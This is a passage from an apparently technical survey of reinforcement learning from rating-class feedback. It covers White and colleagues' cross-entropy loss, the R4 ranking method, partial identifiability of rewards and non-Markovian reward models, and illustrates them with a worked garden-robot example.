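Next, the method divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $n$ ranges, one per class, with boundaries $0 = b_0 \le b_1 \le \dots \le b_n = 1$. It chooses the boundaries so that each range holds as many trajectories as the teacher put in that class. If the teacher called 60 of 100 trajectories "bad", then $b_1$ lies halfway between the 60th and 61st lowest returns. Only the counts have to match at this stage, so the 60 trajectories below $b_1$ needn't be the ones the teacher called bad. Matching counts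 allows the boundaries to differ between a harsh teacher and a lenient one.

The model's probability that the teacher puts $\tau$ in class $i$ is

$$Q_\tau(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde G(\tau) - b_i)(\tilde G(\tau) - b_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-k(\tilde G(\tau) - b_j)(\tilde G(\tau) - b_{j+1})}}.$$

If the return lies inside range $i$, one of the two brackets is positive and the other negative, so the exponent for class $i$ is positive. The exponent for every other class is zero or negative, so class $i$ gets the highest probability. The constant $k$ controls how concentrated the probabilities are. When $k$ is near zero, all classes are about equally likely, and when $k$ is large, one class gets nearly all the probability unless the return is close to a boundary.

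The loss is the cross-entropy, $L = -\sum_\tau \ln Q_\tau(c(\tau))$. A trajectory adds almost nothing to the loss if the model gives the teacher's class a probability near 1, and a lot if that probability is near 0.

Suppose that the reward model for the garden already equals the hidden reward. The returns 4, 2, −1 and −4 become 1, 0.75, 0.375 and 0. The teacher called two routes bad, one neutral and one good, so $b_1 = 0.5625$, halfway between C and B, and $b_2 = 0.875$, halfway between B and A. With $k = 30$, the exponents for route B are −4.22 for bad, 0.70 for neutral and −0.94 for good, and its probability of being neutral is

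$$\frac{e^{0.70}}{e^{-4.22} + e^{0.70} + e^{-0.94}} \approx 0.83.$$

| Trajectory | Normalised return | Probability of "bad" | Probability of "neutral" | Probability of "good" | Teacher's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.84 | good |
| B | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.16 | neutral |
| C | 0.375 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | bad |
| D | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | bad |

The total loss is 0.37, and nearly all of it comes from A and B, which lie close to the boundary between them.

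*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* objects that cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes, so it penalizes mistaking a 3 for a 1 no more than mistaking it for a 4. This is true of cross-entropy in general, but here all the class probabilities are computed from a single return, so they reflect the order of the classes. With the boundaries above, route C would add 4.9 to the loss if the teacher had rated it neutral and 11.5 if the teacher had rated it good.

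Statisticians usually handle ordered classes with ordinal regression, which *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) applies to reward modelling. Ordinal regression also divides a continuous score into classes at thresholds, but it normally learns the thresholds along with the model's other parameters. White and colleagues' algorithm instead recomputes its boundaries from the class counts as the predicted returns change.

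### How many classes?

White and colleagues tested the method with a simulated teacher on Walker and Quadruped, in which simulated robots with two and four legs, respectively, learn to walk. The teacher rated each 50-step segment by comparing its environment return with evenly spaced thresholds. It gave 1,000 ratings for Walker and 2,000 for Quadruped. The researchers trained ten agents for each number of rating classes. For comparison, they also trained agents on preferences between pairs of segments.

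In Walker, more classes gave better policies, and with five or six classes, learning from ratings worked better than learning from preferences. In Quadruped, ratings worked better than preferences with two or three classes, but adding more classes made the policies worse. White and colleagues suspect that their evenly spaced thresholds did not suit Quadruped well.

*Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by members of the same group, reports ten more runs per setting. Increasing the number of classes from three to six raised the average return in Walker from 633 to 798 and lowered it in Quadruped from 454 to 200. Four other control tasks showed no steady trend.

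Although some results favor coarse ratings for Quadruped, another set of runs favors finer ones. Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Quadruped agents with two and with six classes at five values of $k$. Six classes did better every time, for example by 478 to 149 at $k = 1$, but their standard errors were well over 100, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The effect of the number of classes seems to depend on other settings as much as on the task.

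With many classes, some might stay nearly empty, because ratings often come early in training, when almost everything the agent does is bad. Rose and colleagues blame this imbalance for the cases where performance falls as classes are added.

### Tuning the method and changing the loss

Rose and colleagues varied one setting at a time, using simulated ratings for Walker, Quadruped and Cheetah (a two-legged running robot). They tried values of $k$ from 0.1 to 10 with two and six classes. $k = 1$ had the highest average return in four of the six combinations, although many of the differences are within the margin of error. They recommend a value near 1. The multi-task paper, by mostly the same group, used $k = 30$.

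They also tried a new formula for the class probabilities. It replaces the product of two distances with the squared distance from the middle of the range, $m_i = (b_i + b_{i+1})/2$, so that $Q_\tau(i)$ is proportional to $e^{-k(\tilde G(\tau) - m_i)^2}$. The change is smaller than it looks. If $w_i = b_{i+1} - b_i$ is the width of the range, completing the square gives

$$-(\tilde G - b_i)(\tilde G - b_{i+1}) = \frac{w_i^2}{4} - (\tilde G - m_i)^2.$$

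The original formula thus equals the new one apart from a factor of $e^{k w_i^2/4}$, which favours wide classes. When all the ranges are equally wide, the factor cancels and the formulas are identical. When they aren't, the new formula doesn't guarantee that the class containing the return is the most probable. In the garden, "neutral" would become more probable than "bad" at 0.5, although the boundary is at 0.5625. Neither formula consistently did better in the tests of $k$. On Cheetah, Rose and colleagues found the new one less sensitive to the placement of the simulated teacher's thresholds.

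Ordinary neural network settings mattered at least as much. A different activation function (the nonlinear function applied inside the network) raised the return in Cheetah with two classes from 130 to almost 300. In Walker with six classes, randomly switching off 5% of the network during training raised the return from 673 to 850. A version that combined the best settings matched or beat the original in Walker for every number of classes, with less variation between runs. But Rose and colleagues chose these settings using the environment return, so someone who uses ratings because no reward function exists could not tune the method this way.

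Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, describe how class imbalance can break the loss. Training uses small random batches of trajectories, and the algorithm normalises returns and sets class boundaries within each batch. If every trajectory in a batch is rated "bad", the range for "bad" covers the whole interval from 0 to 1. The returns are still stretched to fill that interval, so the batch contains no information about what separates bad from good. Luu and colleagues therefore include every class in each batch and give rare classes more weight in the loss.

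Their other change deals with wrong ratings, which they expected because their teacher was an AI model that rated images of the agent's behaviour. They replace cross-entropy with the absolute error between the model's class probabilities and the teacher's rating, coded as 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest. For one trajectory this works out to

$$\sum_{i} \big|\mathbb{1}[c(\tau) = i] - Q_\tau(i)\big| = 2\big(1 - Q_\tau(c(\tau))\big),$$

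which can never exceed 2. If the model gives the teacher's class a probability of 0.0001, the cross-entropy is 9.2 and the absolute error is just under 2, so a few absurd ratings can't dominate the fit. The drawback is that the gradient also vanishes as this probability approaches zero. A correct rating that the model finds very improbable then has as little influence as a mistaken one.

Luu and colleagues removed these changes one at a time in three simulated robot-arm tasks, with three runs per setting. The absolute error improved most on the original method. Balancing the classes helped most in two of the tasks, sweeping a puck into a hole and opening a drawer.

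*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* combines the cross-entropy with the squared error of its regression on class numbers as

$$L = \frac{L_{\text{CE}}}{2\lambda_1^2} + \ln\lambda_1 + \frac{L_{\text{reg}}}{2\lambda_2^2} + \ln\lambda_2,$$

and learns $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ along with the reward. For given values of the two losses, the best choice is $\lambda_1^2 = L_{\text{CE}}$ and $\lambda_2^2 = L_{\text{reg}}$, which leaves $\tfrac12 \ln(L_{\text{CE}}\, L_{\text{reg}})$ plus a constant. The method therefore amounts to minimising the product of the two losses, so cutting either one by 10% is worth the same. The regression also fixes the scale of the reward, which the normalisation in the cross-entropy leaves open.

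In the experiments, with 2,000 simulated ratings and ten runs per setting, the combined loss consistently beat White and colleagues' loss, and learned weights mostly beat equal ones. With a suitable number of classes, the agents also outperformed agents trained directly on the environment reward in all six control tasks. This is possible because a learned reward can be easier to train on than the reward used for scoring. However, the comparison uses the best of five class counts, chosen after the results were known, so it overstates what a user could expect.

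### The pull towards the middle of a class

Kharyal and colleagues make a more basic objection to White and colleagues' loss. Training can lower the loss by moving the returns of all the trajectories in a class towards the same value, even though the teacher never said the trajectories were equally good.

To see where this pull comes from, write $x$ for a trajectory's normalised return and multiply out the exponent for class $i$:

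$$-k(x - b_i)(x - b_{i+1}) = -kx^2 + 2k\,m_i\,x - k\,b_i b_{i+1}.$$

The term $-kx^2$ is the same for every class and cancels from $Q$. If the boundaries stay fixed, the derivative of the loss for a trajectory that the teacher put in class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = 2k\Big(\sum_{i} Q_\tau(i)\, m_i - m_c\Big).$$

The loss is lowest where the average of the midpoints, weighted by the class probabilities, equals $m_c$, the midpoint of the teacher's class. For a class in the middle of the scale, this happens at or near the middle of its range. For the lowest class, the average is always above $m_c$, so the loss keeps falling until the return reaches 0. For the highest class, it keeps falling until the return reaches 1. These two classes are exceptions to White and colleagues' statement that the probability of every class peaks at the middle of its range.

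Kharyal and colleagues give a counterexample in which every return under the hidden reward lies slightly above the middle of its class. The hidden reward then fits all the ratings but doesn't minimise the loss. In their argument, the boundaries are fixed, whereas the algorithm moves them as the predicted returns change. The garden provides an example that doesn't need this simplification.

All four routes have the same length, so adding a constant to every step reward or multiplying all of them by a positive constant leaves the normalised returns unchanged. We can therefore set path to 1 and grass to 0, which leaves only the value of a flowerbed step to find. With $k = 30$ and the boundaries recomputed each time, the loss is:

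| Reward for a flowerbed step | Loss |
|---|---|
| −2 (the hidden reward) | 0.37 |
| −0.27 (the minimum) | 0.12 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.13 |

A reward with no flower penalty gives a much lower loss than one with the correct penalty. Under the hidden reward, the neutral route is at 0.75, close to the good one at 1, and moving the neutral route nearer the centre lowers the loss. The best-fitting reward correctly ranks flowerbeds below grass, unlike regression on the class numbers 0, 1 and 2. But a robot trained on it would choose PPFF, with a learned return of 1.46, over GGGG, with a return of 0, even though the hidden return is −2 for PPFF and 0 for GGGG.

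This problem is worse when the teacher is more consistent. If a teacher picked classes at random with the probabilities $Q$ given by the hidden reward, and the boundaries were right, the hidden reward would minimise the expected cross-entropy. A trajectory near a boundary would sometimes get one rating and sometimes the other, which would keep its fitted return near the boundary. The garden teacher always gives the same route the same rating, so minimising the loss pushes the routes' fitted returns far from the boundaries.

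A small $k$ represents a noisy teacher, but it weakens the evidence from each rating. At $k = 1$, the loss for the garden stays between 3.55 and 3.64 for every reward that puts the classes in the right order, so four ratings barely distinguish between these rewards.

### Fitting the order of the classes

Kharyal and colleagues propose a method called R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL), which uses only the order of the classes. At each training step it draws one trajectory from every class, so that the correct ranking of the $n$ trajectories is known: the one from class 0 should have the lowest return, the one from class 1 the next lowest, and so on. The algorithm predicts their returns, ranks them from 0 to $n-1$, and compares the ranks with the rating classes:

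$$L_{\text{rMSE}} = \frac1n \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \big(\hat R(\tau_i) - c(\tau_i)\big)^2.$$

Here $\hat R(\tau_i)$ is the rank of the predicted return, and rMSE stands for ranking mean squared error. The algorithm averages the loss over 64 such draws before updating the reward model.

Ordinary ranks are useless for gradient descent. A small change in a return usually leaves every rank as it was, and occasionally makes two ranks jump, so the derivative is either zero or undefined. R4 uses the "soft" ranks that Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*. Divide the predicted returns by a constant $\beta$, the regularisation strength, and find the nearest point among all weighted averages of the possible rankings:

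$$\hat R = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \Big\| y - \frac{\hat G}{\beta} \Big\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{P} = \text{the convex hull of all orderings of } (0, 1, \dots, n-1).$$

If neighbouring returns differ by at least $\beta$, the nearest point is an exact ranking. If they are closer, the soft ranks are fractions that change smoothly with the returns. As $\beta$ grows, all the ranks approach their average.

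For example, suppose that an untrained reward model gives 0.1 for path, 0.2 for grass and 0.3 for flowerbeds. The algorithm draws routes A, B and C, whose predicted returns are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, in exactly the wrong order. With $\beta = 1$ the soft ranks are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The ratings are 2, 1 and 0, so the loss is

$$\tfrac13\big[(0.8 - 2)^2 + (1.0 - 1)^2 + (1.2 - 0)^2\big] = 0.96.$$

If the return of A rises to 0.5, it is still the lowest, so its ordinary rank stays 0. But the soft ranks become 0.87, 0.97 and 1.17, and the loss drops to 0.88, giving gradient descent the signal it needs. Under the hidden reward, the returns are 4, 2 and −1, the soft ranks are exactly 2, 1 and 0, and the loss is zero.

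Routes C and D are both rated bad, so the algorithm never samples them together and nothing pushes their returns towards each other. Kharyal and colleagues list this as an advantage over White and colleagues' loss, along with letting a teacher add or merge classes during training. R4 removes one hyperparameter (a setting that someone must choose), $k$, and adds another, $\beta$. Kharyal and colleagues say that it also removes the class boundaries as hyperparameters, but White and colleagues already compute those from the ratings.

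Drawing one trajectory from each class also gives rare classes as much influence as common ones, which is similar to how Luu and colleagues correct for imbalance. But if only one trajectory has the top rating, it appears in every draw, so a mistake in its rating affects all of them.

### What "complete and minimal" means

The theory behind R4 concerns which reward functions minimise the loss. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of reward functions that the model can represent and that put every two rated trajectories from different classes in the right order:

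$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, r_\theta : c(\tau) < c(\tau') \Rightarrow G_\theta(\tau) < G_\theta(\tau') \ \text{ for all } \tau, \tau' \in \mathcal{D} \,\}.$$

Kharyal and colleagues assume a fixed hidden reward $r^*$, error-free ratings, a model that can represent $r^*$, and a ranking function that gives exact ranks. Under these assumptions, they state in Proposition 1 that $r^*$ always minimises the R4 loss but doesn't always minimise White and colleagues' loss. In Theorem 1, they state the stronger result that the minimisers of the R4 loss are exactly the members of $\mathcal{R}$.

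A reward in $\mathcal{R}$ correctly ranks any draw of one trajectory per class, so its loss is zero. Conversely, if a reward has zero loss on every possible draw, it ranks every draw correctly. Any two trajectories from different classes appear together in some draw, so the reward belongs to $\mathcal{R}$.

Kharyal and colleagues call the solution set complete because it includes every reward that agrees with the ratings, and minimal because it includes no others. Such a set can still be large, and its members can lead to different policies. In the garden, a reward belongs to $\mathcal{R}$ whenever a path step is worth more than either a grass step or a flowerbed step. The set therefore contains both the hidden reward and a reward of 1 for path, 0 for grass and 0.9 for flowerbeds, which would send the robot through the flowers whenever it couldn't reach the path. Both have an R4 loss of zero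 under exact ranking, and the theorem gives no reason to expect training to end at one rather than the other.

The guarantee also doesn't depend on squared errors. A loss that counted wrongly ordered pairs would have the same minimisers, though gradient descent couldn't minimise it. The theorem shows that R4 doesn't favour any of the rewards that fit over the others, as long as the ranks are exact.

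Soft ranks can be inexact when returns are close together. For example, dividing the hidden reward by 100 preserves the order of the returns, but with $\beta = 1$ the soft ranks of A, B and C become 1.02, 1.00 and 0.97, and the loss is about 0.63. In practice, the loss therefore also pushes the returns of different classes at least $\beta$ apart.

Theorem 2 allows for some inexactness. It assumes that each soft rank is within $\epsilon$ of the true rank, where

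$$\epsilon < \frac{\sqrt{2n} - 2}{n - 2}, \qquad n > 2.$$

The limit on $\epsilon$ is 0.45 for three classes and 0.31 for ten. The theorem states that, for $\epsilon$ below this limit, the rewards with a loss of at most $\epsilon^2$ are exactly the members of $\mathcal{R}$. If the order is right, no soft rank is off by more than $\epsilon$, so the loss is at most $\epsilon^2$. If the order is wrong, at least two true ranks are off by 1 or more. The corresponding soft ranks are then off by at least $1 - \epsilon$, so the loss is at least $2(1-\epsilon)^2/n$, which is larger than $\epsilon^2$ when $\epsilon$ is below the limit.

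No continuous ranking function can satisfy this assumption for all returns. When two returns cross, their true ranks swap, so a continuous function must be off by at least 0.5 at the crossing point, which is over the limit. The theorem therefore applies only when the predicted returns are far enough apart. It also requires the loss to be low on each draw, but training lowers the average loss over many draws, which can be low even when a few pairs are in the wrong order.

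In an appendix, Kharyal and colleagues drop the assumption of error-free ratings. They let the teacher's ratings vary at random and write $\mu(\tau)$ for the average rating that $\tau$ would receive. The expected squared error for that trajectory is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R(\tau) - c(\tau))^2\big] = (\hat R(\tau) - \mu(\tau))^2 + \operatorname{Var}(c(\tau)),$$

which is lowest when the soft rank equals the average rating. Training can therefore recover the right order if better trajectories get higher ratings on average, even when many individual ratings are wrong. The analysis leaves out one complication, which is that a wrong rating also changes the class from which the algorithm draws the trajectory.

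### R4 in simulation

In the offline experiments, Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with White and colleagues' loss. They recorded trajectories from an agent as it learned from the environment reward, and sampled the same number from each simulated rating class. They used each loss to train five reward models, and used each model to train a new agent. The tasks were Reacher (moving a robot arm to a target), Inverted Double Pendulum (balancing two jointed poles on a cart) and Half Cheetah. They compared the agents' final return and the area under the learning curve, which is larger for agents that learn faster.

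| Task | Final return, R4 | Final return, White and colleagues' loss | p-value, final return | p-value, area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Half Cheetah | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

R4 had the better average on both measures in all three tasks. The paper reports a significant advantage (p < 0.03) on at least one measure in every task, but the lowest p-value for Reacher is 0.040. Correcting for two tests per task would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, and only the pendulum and Half Cheetah results would meet it. The experiment's strength is that both losses were tested with the same data, network and training procedure.

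In the online experiments, a simulated teacher rated segments while the agent was learning. The six tasks all involved simulated robots walking, running or standing. Besides White and colleagues' method, the comparison included PEBBLE, SURF and QPA, three methods that learn from pairwise preferences. Each method had five runs per task. The average final returns were:

| Task | R4 | White and colleagues | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
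|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 had the highest average in five of the six tasks, sometimes by a very wide margin, but the significance tests are less convincing. Kharyal and colleagues lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125 because they made four comparisons per task. They state that R4 learned significantly faster than every other method in three tasks, but their p-values for the area under the curve support this only for the standing humanoid.

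The p-values for final returns look too small. On the Walker walking task, R4 averaged 737 with a standard deviation of 173, and QPA averaged 627 with a standard deviation of 199. The reported p-value is 0.005, but a test on five runs per method would give about 0.4. The test probably counted several episodes from the same run as independent data.

The label budgets were equal, with one rating counting the same as one preference. This favoured the preference methods in viewing time, since their teacher had to watch two segments for each label. R4 had the advantage in information, because its simulated teacher began with as many as 17 classes, while a preference was only a choice of the better of two segments. R4 also had its own schedule for requesting ratings and its own way of choosing segments, so these results don't isolate the effect of the loss as the offline ones do.

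White and colleagues' method did much worse here than in its developers' own experiments. It scored 77 on the walking Walker task, whereas Rose and colleagues' agents often scored above 900 on Walker. Rose and colleagues used a different training algorithm and 1,000 ratings, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that a better-tuned version would have been a stronger competitor.

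Kharyal and colleagues also tested robustness to rating errors in the pendulum task by randomly moving a share of the ratings up or down one class. R4 with 80% of its ratings changed did about as well as White and colleagues' loss with 10% changed. This kind of noise does R4 little harm because upward and downward shifts largely cancel, leaving the average ratings in the right order. In Reacher, varying the number of classes changed the results of White and colleagues' loss but had little effect on R4's.

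The researchers also checked the learned rewards directly by correlating how the learned and environment rewards ranked the training trajectories. R4 had the highest correlation in two of three tasks. In the third, the running Cheetah, R4's correlation was 0.60 and PEBBLE's was 0.88, but the agents trained with R4 finished with an average return of 748, compared with 464 for those trained with PEBBLE.

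## What the ratings leave undetermined

As the garden has shown, many reward functions can fit the same ratings. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study this problem, known as partial identifiability. Even unlimited data may not single out the hidden reward, but this does no harm if all the remaining candidates have the same optimal policies. Write $f(r)$ for the data that a teacher with reward $r$ would supply and $g(r)$ for the policies that are optimal under $r$. The data are good enough for training a policy if

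$$f(r) = f(r^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(r) = g(r^*).$$

### Changes that keep the optimal policy

Multiplying every step reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the best policy stays the best. Potential-based shaping is a less obvious harmless change. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state that is zero at the end of a run, and let

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

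where $s'$ is the next state. Along a trajectory, each $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels against the $-\Phi(s)$ of the following step, which leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$. All trajectories from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount.

In the garden, let $\Phi$ be 1 on the path and 0 elsewhere. The robot starts outside the path. It earns an extra 1 for stepping onto the path and loses 1 for stepping off it or finishing on it. The extra rewards are +1, −1, 0 and 0 for PGGF and +1, 0, 0 and −1 for PPPP, so they sum to zero in both cases.

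Skalse and colleagues also describe every reward that has the same optimal policies as $r^*$. A reward $r'$ qualifies exactly when some function $\Psi$ of the state satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r'(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s) \quad \text{for all } s, a,$$

with equality for the actions that are optimal under $r^*$ and for no others. This is a generous condition, since the reward for a bad action can be wrong by any amount as long as the action stays bad.

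Even if a teacher gave the exact return of every possible trajectory, the step rewards would not be fully determined. They could still be shaped by a potential that is zero at the start, or changed on transitions the agent can never reach. Neither change affects the optimal policy in that environment, so exact returns are enough to determine it. Least squares recovered the garden's exact rewards because a model with one weight per surface can't represent the shaping terms.

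### How much is grass worth?

Rating classes narrow down the rewards less than exact returns do. As before, shifting or rescaling all the step rewards leaves the order of the four-step routes unchanged. For example, adding 2 to the hidden rewards and dividing by 3 gives 1 for path, 0 for flowerbeds and 2/3 for grass. Every reward that fits the ratings of A to D puts path above flowerbeds, so each candidate can be shifted and rescaled to make path 1 and flowerbeds 0. The candidates then differ only in $g$, the value of a grass step.

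The ratings of A to D require only $g < 1$, so $g = -1/6$ is consistent with them. This value corresponds to the weights 1/2, −1/12 and 0 from the regression on class numbers, which rank flowers above grass.

Rating the route PGGG as well rules out the faulty weights. Its hidden return is 1, which the teacher calls neutral. The faulty weights give it $1/2 - 3/12 = 1/4$, less than the 1/3 they give to C, even though the teacher rated C bad. Under any weights, PGGG can score higher than PGGF only if grass is worth more than flowerbeds.

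| Rated routes | Values of $g$ that fit |
|---|---|
| A to D | below 1 |
| A to D and PGGG (neutral) | between 0 and 1 |
| The same five and GGGG (neutral) | between 1/2 and 1 |
| All 81 four-step routes | between 1/2 and 1 |

GGGG must beat PGGF, so $4g > 1 + 2g$, which narrows the range of $g$. The other 75 routes don't narrow it further, even though the teacher makes no mistakes.

The remaining range of $g$ can still affect the robot's choice. Suppose an obstacle forces the robot to choose between PPPF and GGGG, which the teacher rates neutral. Their rescaled returns are 3 and $4g$, so the robot should choose PPPF if $g$ is below 3/4, as it is under the hidden reward. A robot using a model with $g = 0.9$, which fits all 81 ratings, would choose GGGG, with a regret of 1 in the original units. A pairwise preference between the two routes would determine which one the robot should choose.

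### Chance requires more than an order

Finer classes would help with that choice, but they can't always help when outcomes are random. Suppose a run in the garden lasts only one step. Consistent ratings can then establish only that the path is better than grass and grass is better than flowerbeds, however many classes the teacher uses. Suppose also that the robot must choose between a certain step on grass, worth $g$, and a slippery stone that drops it on the path or in the flowerbed with equal probability, with an expected value of 1/2. The right choice depends on whether $g$ is above 1/2, which can't be determined from ratings of finished runs.

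Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study give enough information to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they reveal only the order of returns. Error-free ratings with unknown cut-offs reveal no more than that order, so they aren't sufficient either.

A teacher who makes mistakes can reveal more. A common model of comparisons assumes that the teacher prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$ with probability

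$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(G^*(\tau) - G^*(\tau'))}},$$

where $\beta$ measures the teacher's reliability. With enough repetitions, the share of mistakes shows how far apart the two returns are. Similarly, a route that gets "neutral" half the time and "good" the other half must lie near the boundary between them. This works only if the teacher's errors really follow the assumed formula, and people are inconsistent in other ways too.

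Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the policy whose regret is smallest in the worst case. With $\mathcal{R}$ for the set of rewards that fit, the policy solves

$$\min_\pi \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big[\max_{\pi'} J_r(\pi') - J_r(\pi)\Big].$$

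For PPPF against GGGG, with $g$ anywhere between 1/2 and 1, either route could be worse than the other by up to 1 on the rescaled values. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1/2, the lowest limit possible. Lazzati and Metelli call this minimum the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the task, and it can be used before deployment to judge whether the teacher should supply more feedback. Their algorithm only estimates how much better one given policy is than another, so it doesn't yet train a robust policy.

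### Different lengths and different environments

Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change which run is best unless all runs have the same length. Suppose the robot can leave the garden at any time. Adding 3 to each hidden reward makes path worth 4, grass 3 and flowerbeds 1, so seventeen steps through the flowerbeds earn 17, more than the 16 for PPPP. Subtracting 3 instead gives −2, −3 and −5, so a two-step exit across the grass (−6) scores higher than four steps on the path (−8). Both altered rewards give the same ranking of four-step routes as the hidden reward.

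This is a practical risk when the teacher rates segments of equal length but the agent's runs can end early. The ratings then contain no information about whether the agent should hurry or linger. Rating even one run of a different length helps. Suppose the robot leaves after PP, with a hidden return of 2, and the teacher calls this neutral. If $c$ is the constant added to each step, PP must score below A and above C:

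$$-1 + 4c \;<\; 2 + 2c \;<\; 4 + 4c,$$

so $c$ lies between −1 and 1.5, which excludes both 3 and −3.

A change of environment can have the same effect, since a constant that was harmless in the four-step garden becomes harmful in one with an exit. Skalse and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees good behaviour if the new environment has very different reachable states, because the reward there depends mostly on how the learning algorithm generalises. They prove a stronger result for demonstrations, which is that if the reward may depend on the next state, demonstrations leave the expected reward in the new environment completely undetermined wherever the two environments' transition probabilities differ.

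### Ratings that no step reward can produce

So far at least one step reward, the hidden one, has fitted the ratings. Sometimes none does. Call a teacher's ratings Markovian if there is a step reward $r$ such that

$$c(\tau) < c(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; G_r(\tau) < G_r(\tau') \quad \text{for all } \tau, \tau',$$

and non-Markovian otherwise. For example, a teacher wants the robot to inspect both the path and the lawn in two steps, in either order. PG and GP are good, while PP and GG are bad. For any step reward,

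$$G_r(\text{PG}) + G_r(\text{GP}) = (1+\gamma)\big(r(\text{P}) + r(\text{G})\big) = G_r(\text{PP}) + G_r(\text{GG}).$$

The two good routes have the same combined total as the two bad ones, so they can't both score higher than both bad routes. A state that records past visits would solve the problem, as it would for the teacher who minds only whether the robot enters the flowerbed. Whether ratings are Markovian therefore depends on what the state includes.

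*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses an example of this form to prove that some tasks have no Markovian reward. The result covers tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. Ratings are closest to the last of these. Another example in the paper is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the robot may choose any direction but must then keep to it. Its position alone doesn't show which direction it chose.

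A linear program can efficiently test whether any step reward fits the ratings. Each pair of trajectories in different rating classes gives one linear inequality in the unknown step rewards, and the program finds bounded rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the largest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no step reward fits. On real ratings, the test could not distinguish a teacher whose ratings depend on history from one who made a single mistake.

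Abel and colleagues tested small random environments, most with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. These shares are a poor guide to how often the problem arises in practice, because the tasks people want done are not random. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward that works in all of them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) identifies when Markovian rewards suffice for three more specific kinds of task, including those with several objectives and those in which the teacher cares about risk.

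### Reward models with memory

If the state lacks something the teacher cares about, the reward model can try to learn it. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, add a hidden state $h$ that accumulates over the trajectory:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t).$$

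The hidden state may represent a fact about the world, such as whether the robot holds a key, or something in the teacher, such as a mood worsened by earlier events. The algorithm has to learn the update rule $\delta$ as well as the reward. Early and colleagues use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries a list of numbers from step to step, and fit it to whole-trajectory returns by least squares. Losses for rating classes could replace the squared error, since they also need only a predicted return.

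In one of their five simulated tasks, a treasure has value only if the agent has already collected a key, but the state contains only the agent's position. A model without memory predicted returns with a mean squared error of 7.8, while the three LSTM models had errors between 0.36 and 0.49.

The policy also needs the memory. Agents trained on the true reward but without the true hidden state performed poorly. Early and colleagues therefore give the agent both the learned reward and the learned hidden state, which makes the problem Markovian again. In a lunar-landing task where the craft must land, wait, then take off and hover, only agents using the best of the three LSTM designs reliably learned to hover. They outperformed even agents given the true reward and hidden state.

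Programs generated all the labels, which were exact numerical returns except in tests where the researchers swapped some of them. The researchers also limited the hidden state to two numbers because they knew that two were enough. With human ratings, nobody would know how much memory to allow, and memory adds ambiguity because a model that remembers the entire route can fit any ratings, whatever it predicts for unrated routes.

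A reward machine restricts the memory to a finite automaton, which changes state when certain events happen, such as picking up the key. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that adding a correct machine state to the agent's observation also restores the Markov property. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) uses trajectories and a policy that depends on recent history to infer such machines without observing rewards. At best, this recovers everything about the machine except the names of its states and events, another harmless ambiguity.

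### Maximising the chance of a "good" label

It is also possible to skip the step reward and model the label directly. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study an agent that receives one label, good (1) or bad (0), at the end of each run. They assume a logistic model,

$$P(y = 1 \mid \tau) = \mu\big(w^{*\top}\phi(\tau)\big), \qquad \mu(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

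The agent knows the features $\phi(\tau)$, which describe the whole trajectory, but not the weights $w^*$. A feature can be anything computable from the trajectory, such as whether the robot visited both surfaces, so the model covers non-Markovian ratings if someone has supplied the right features. The agent tries to maximise the expected number of good labels.

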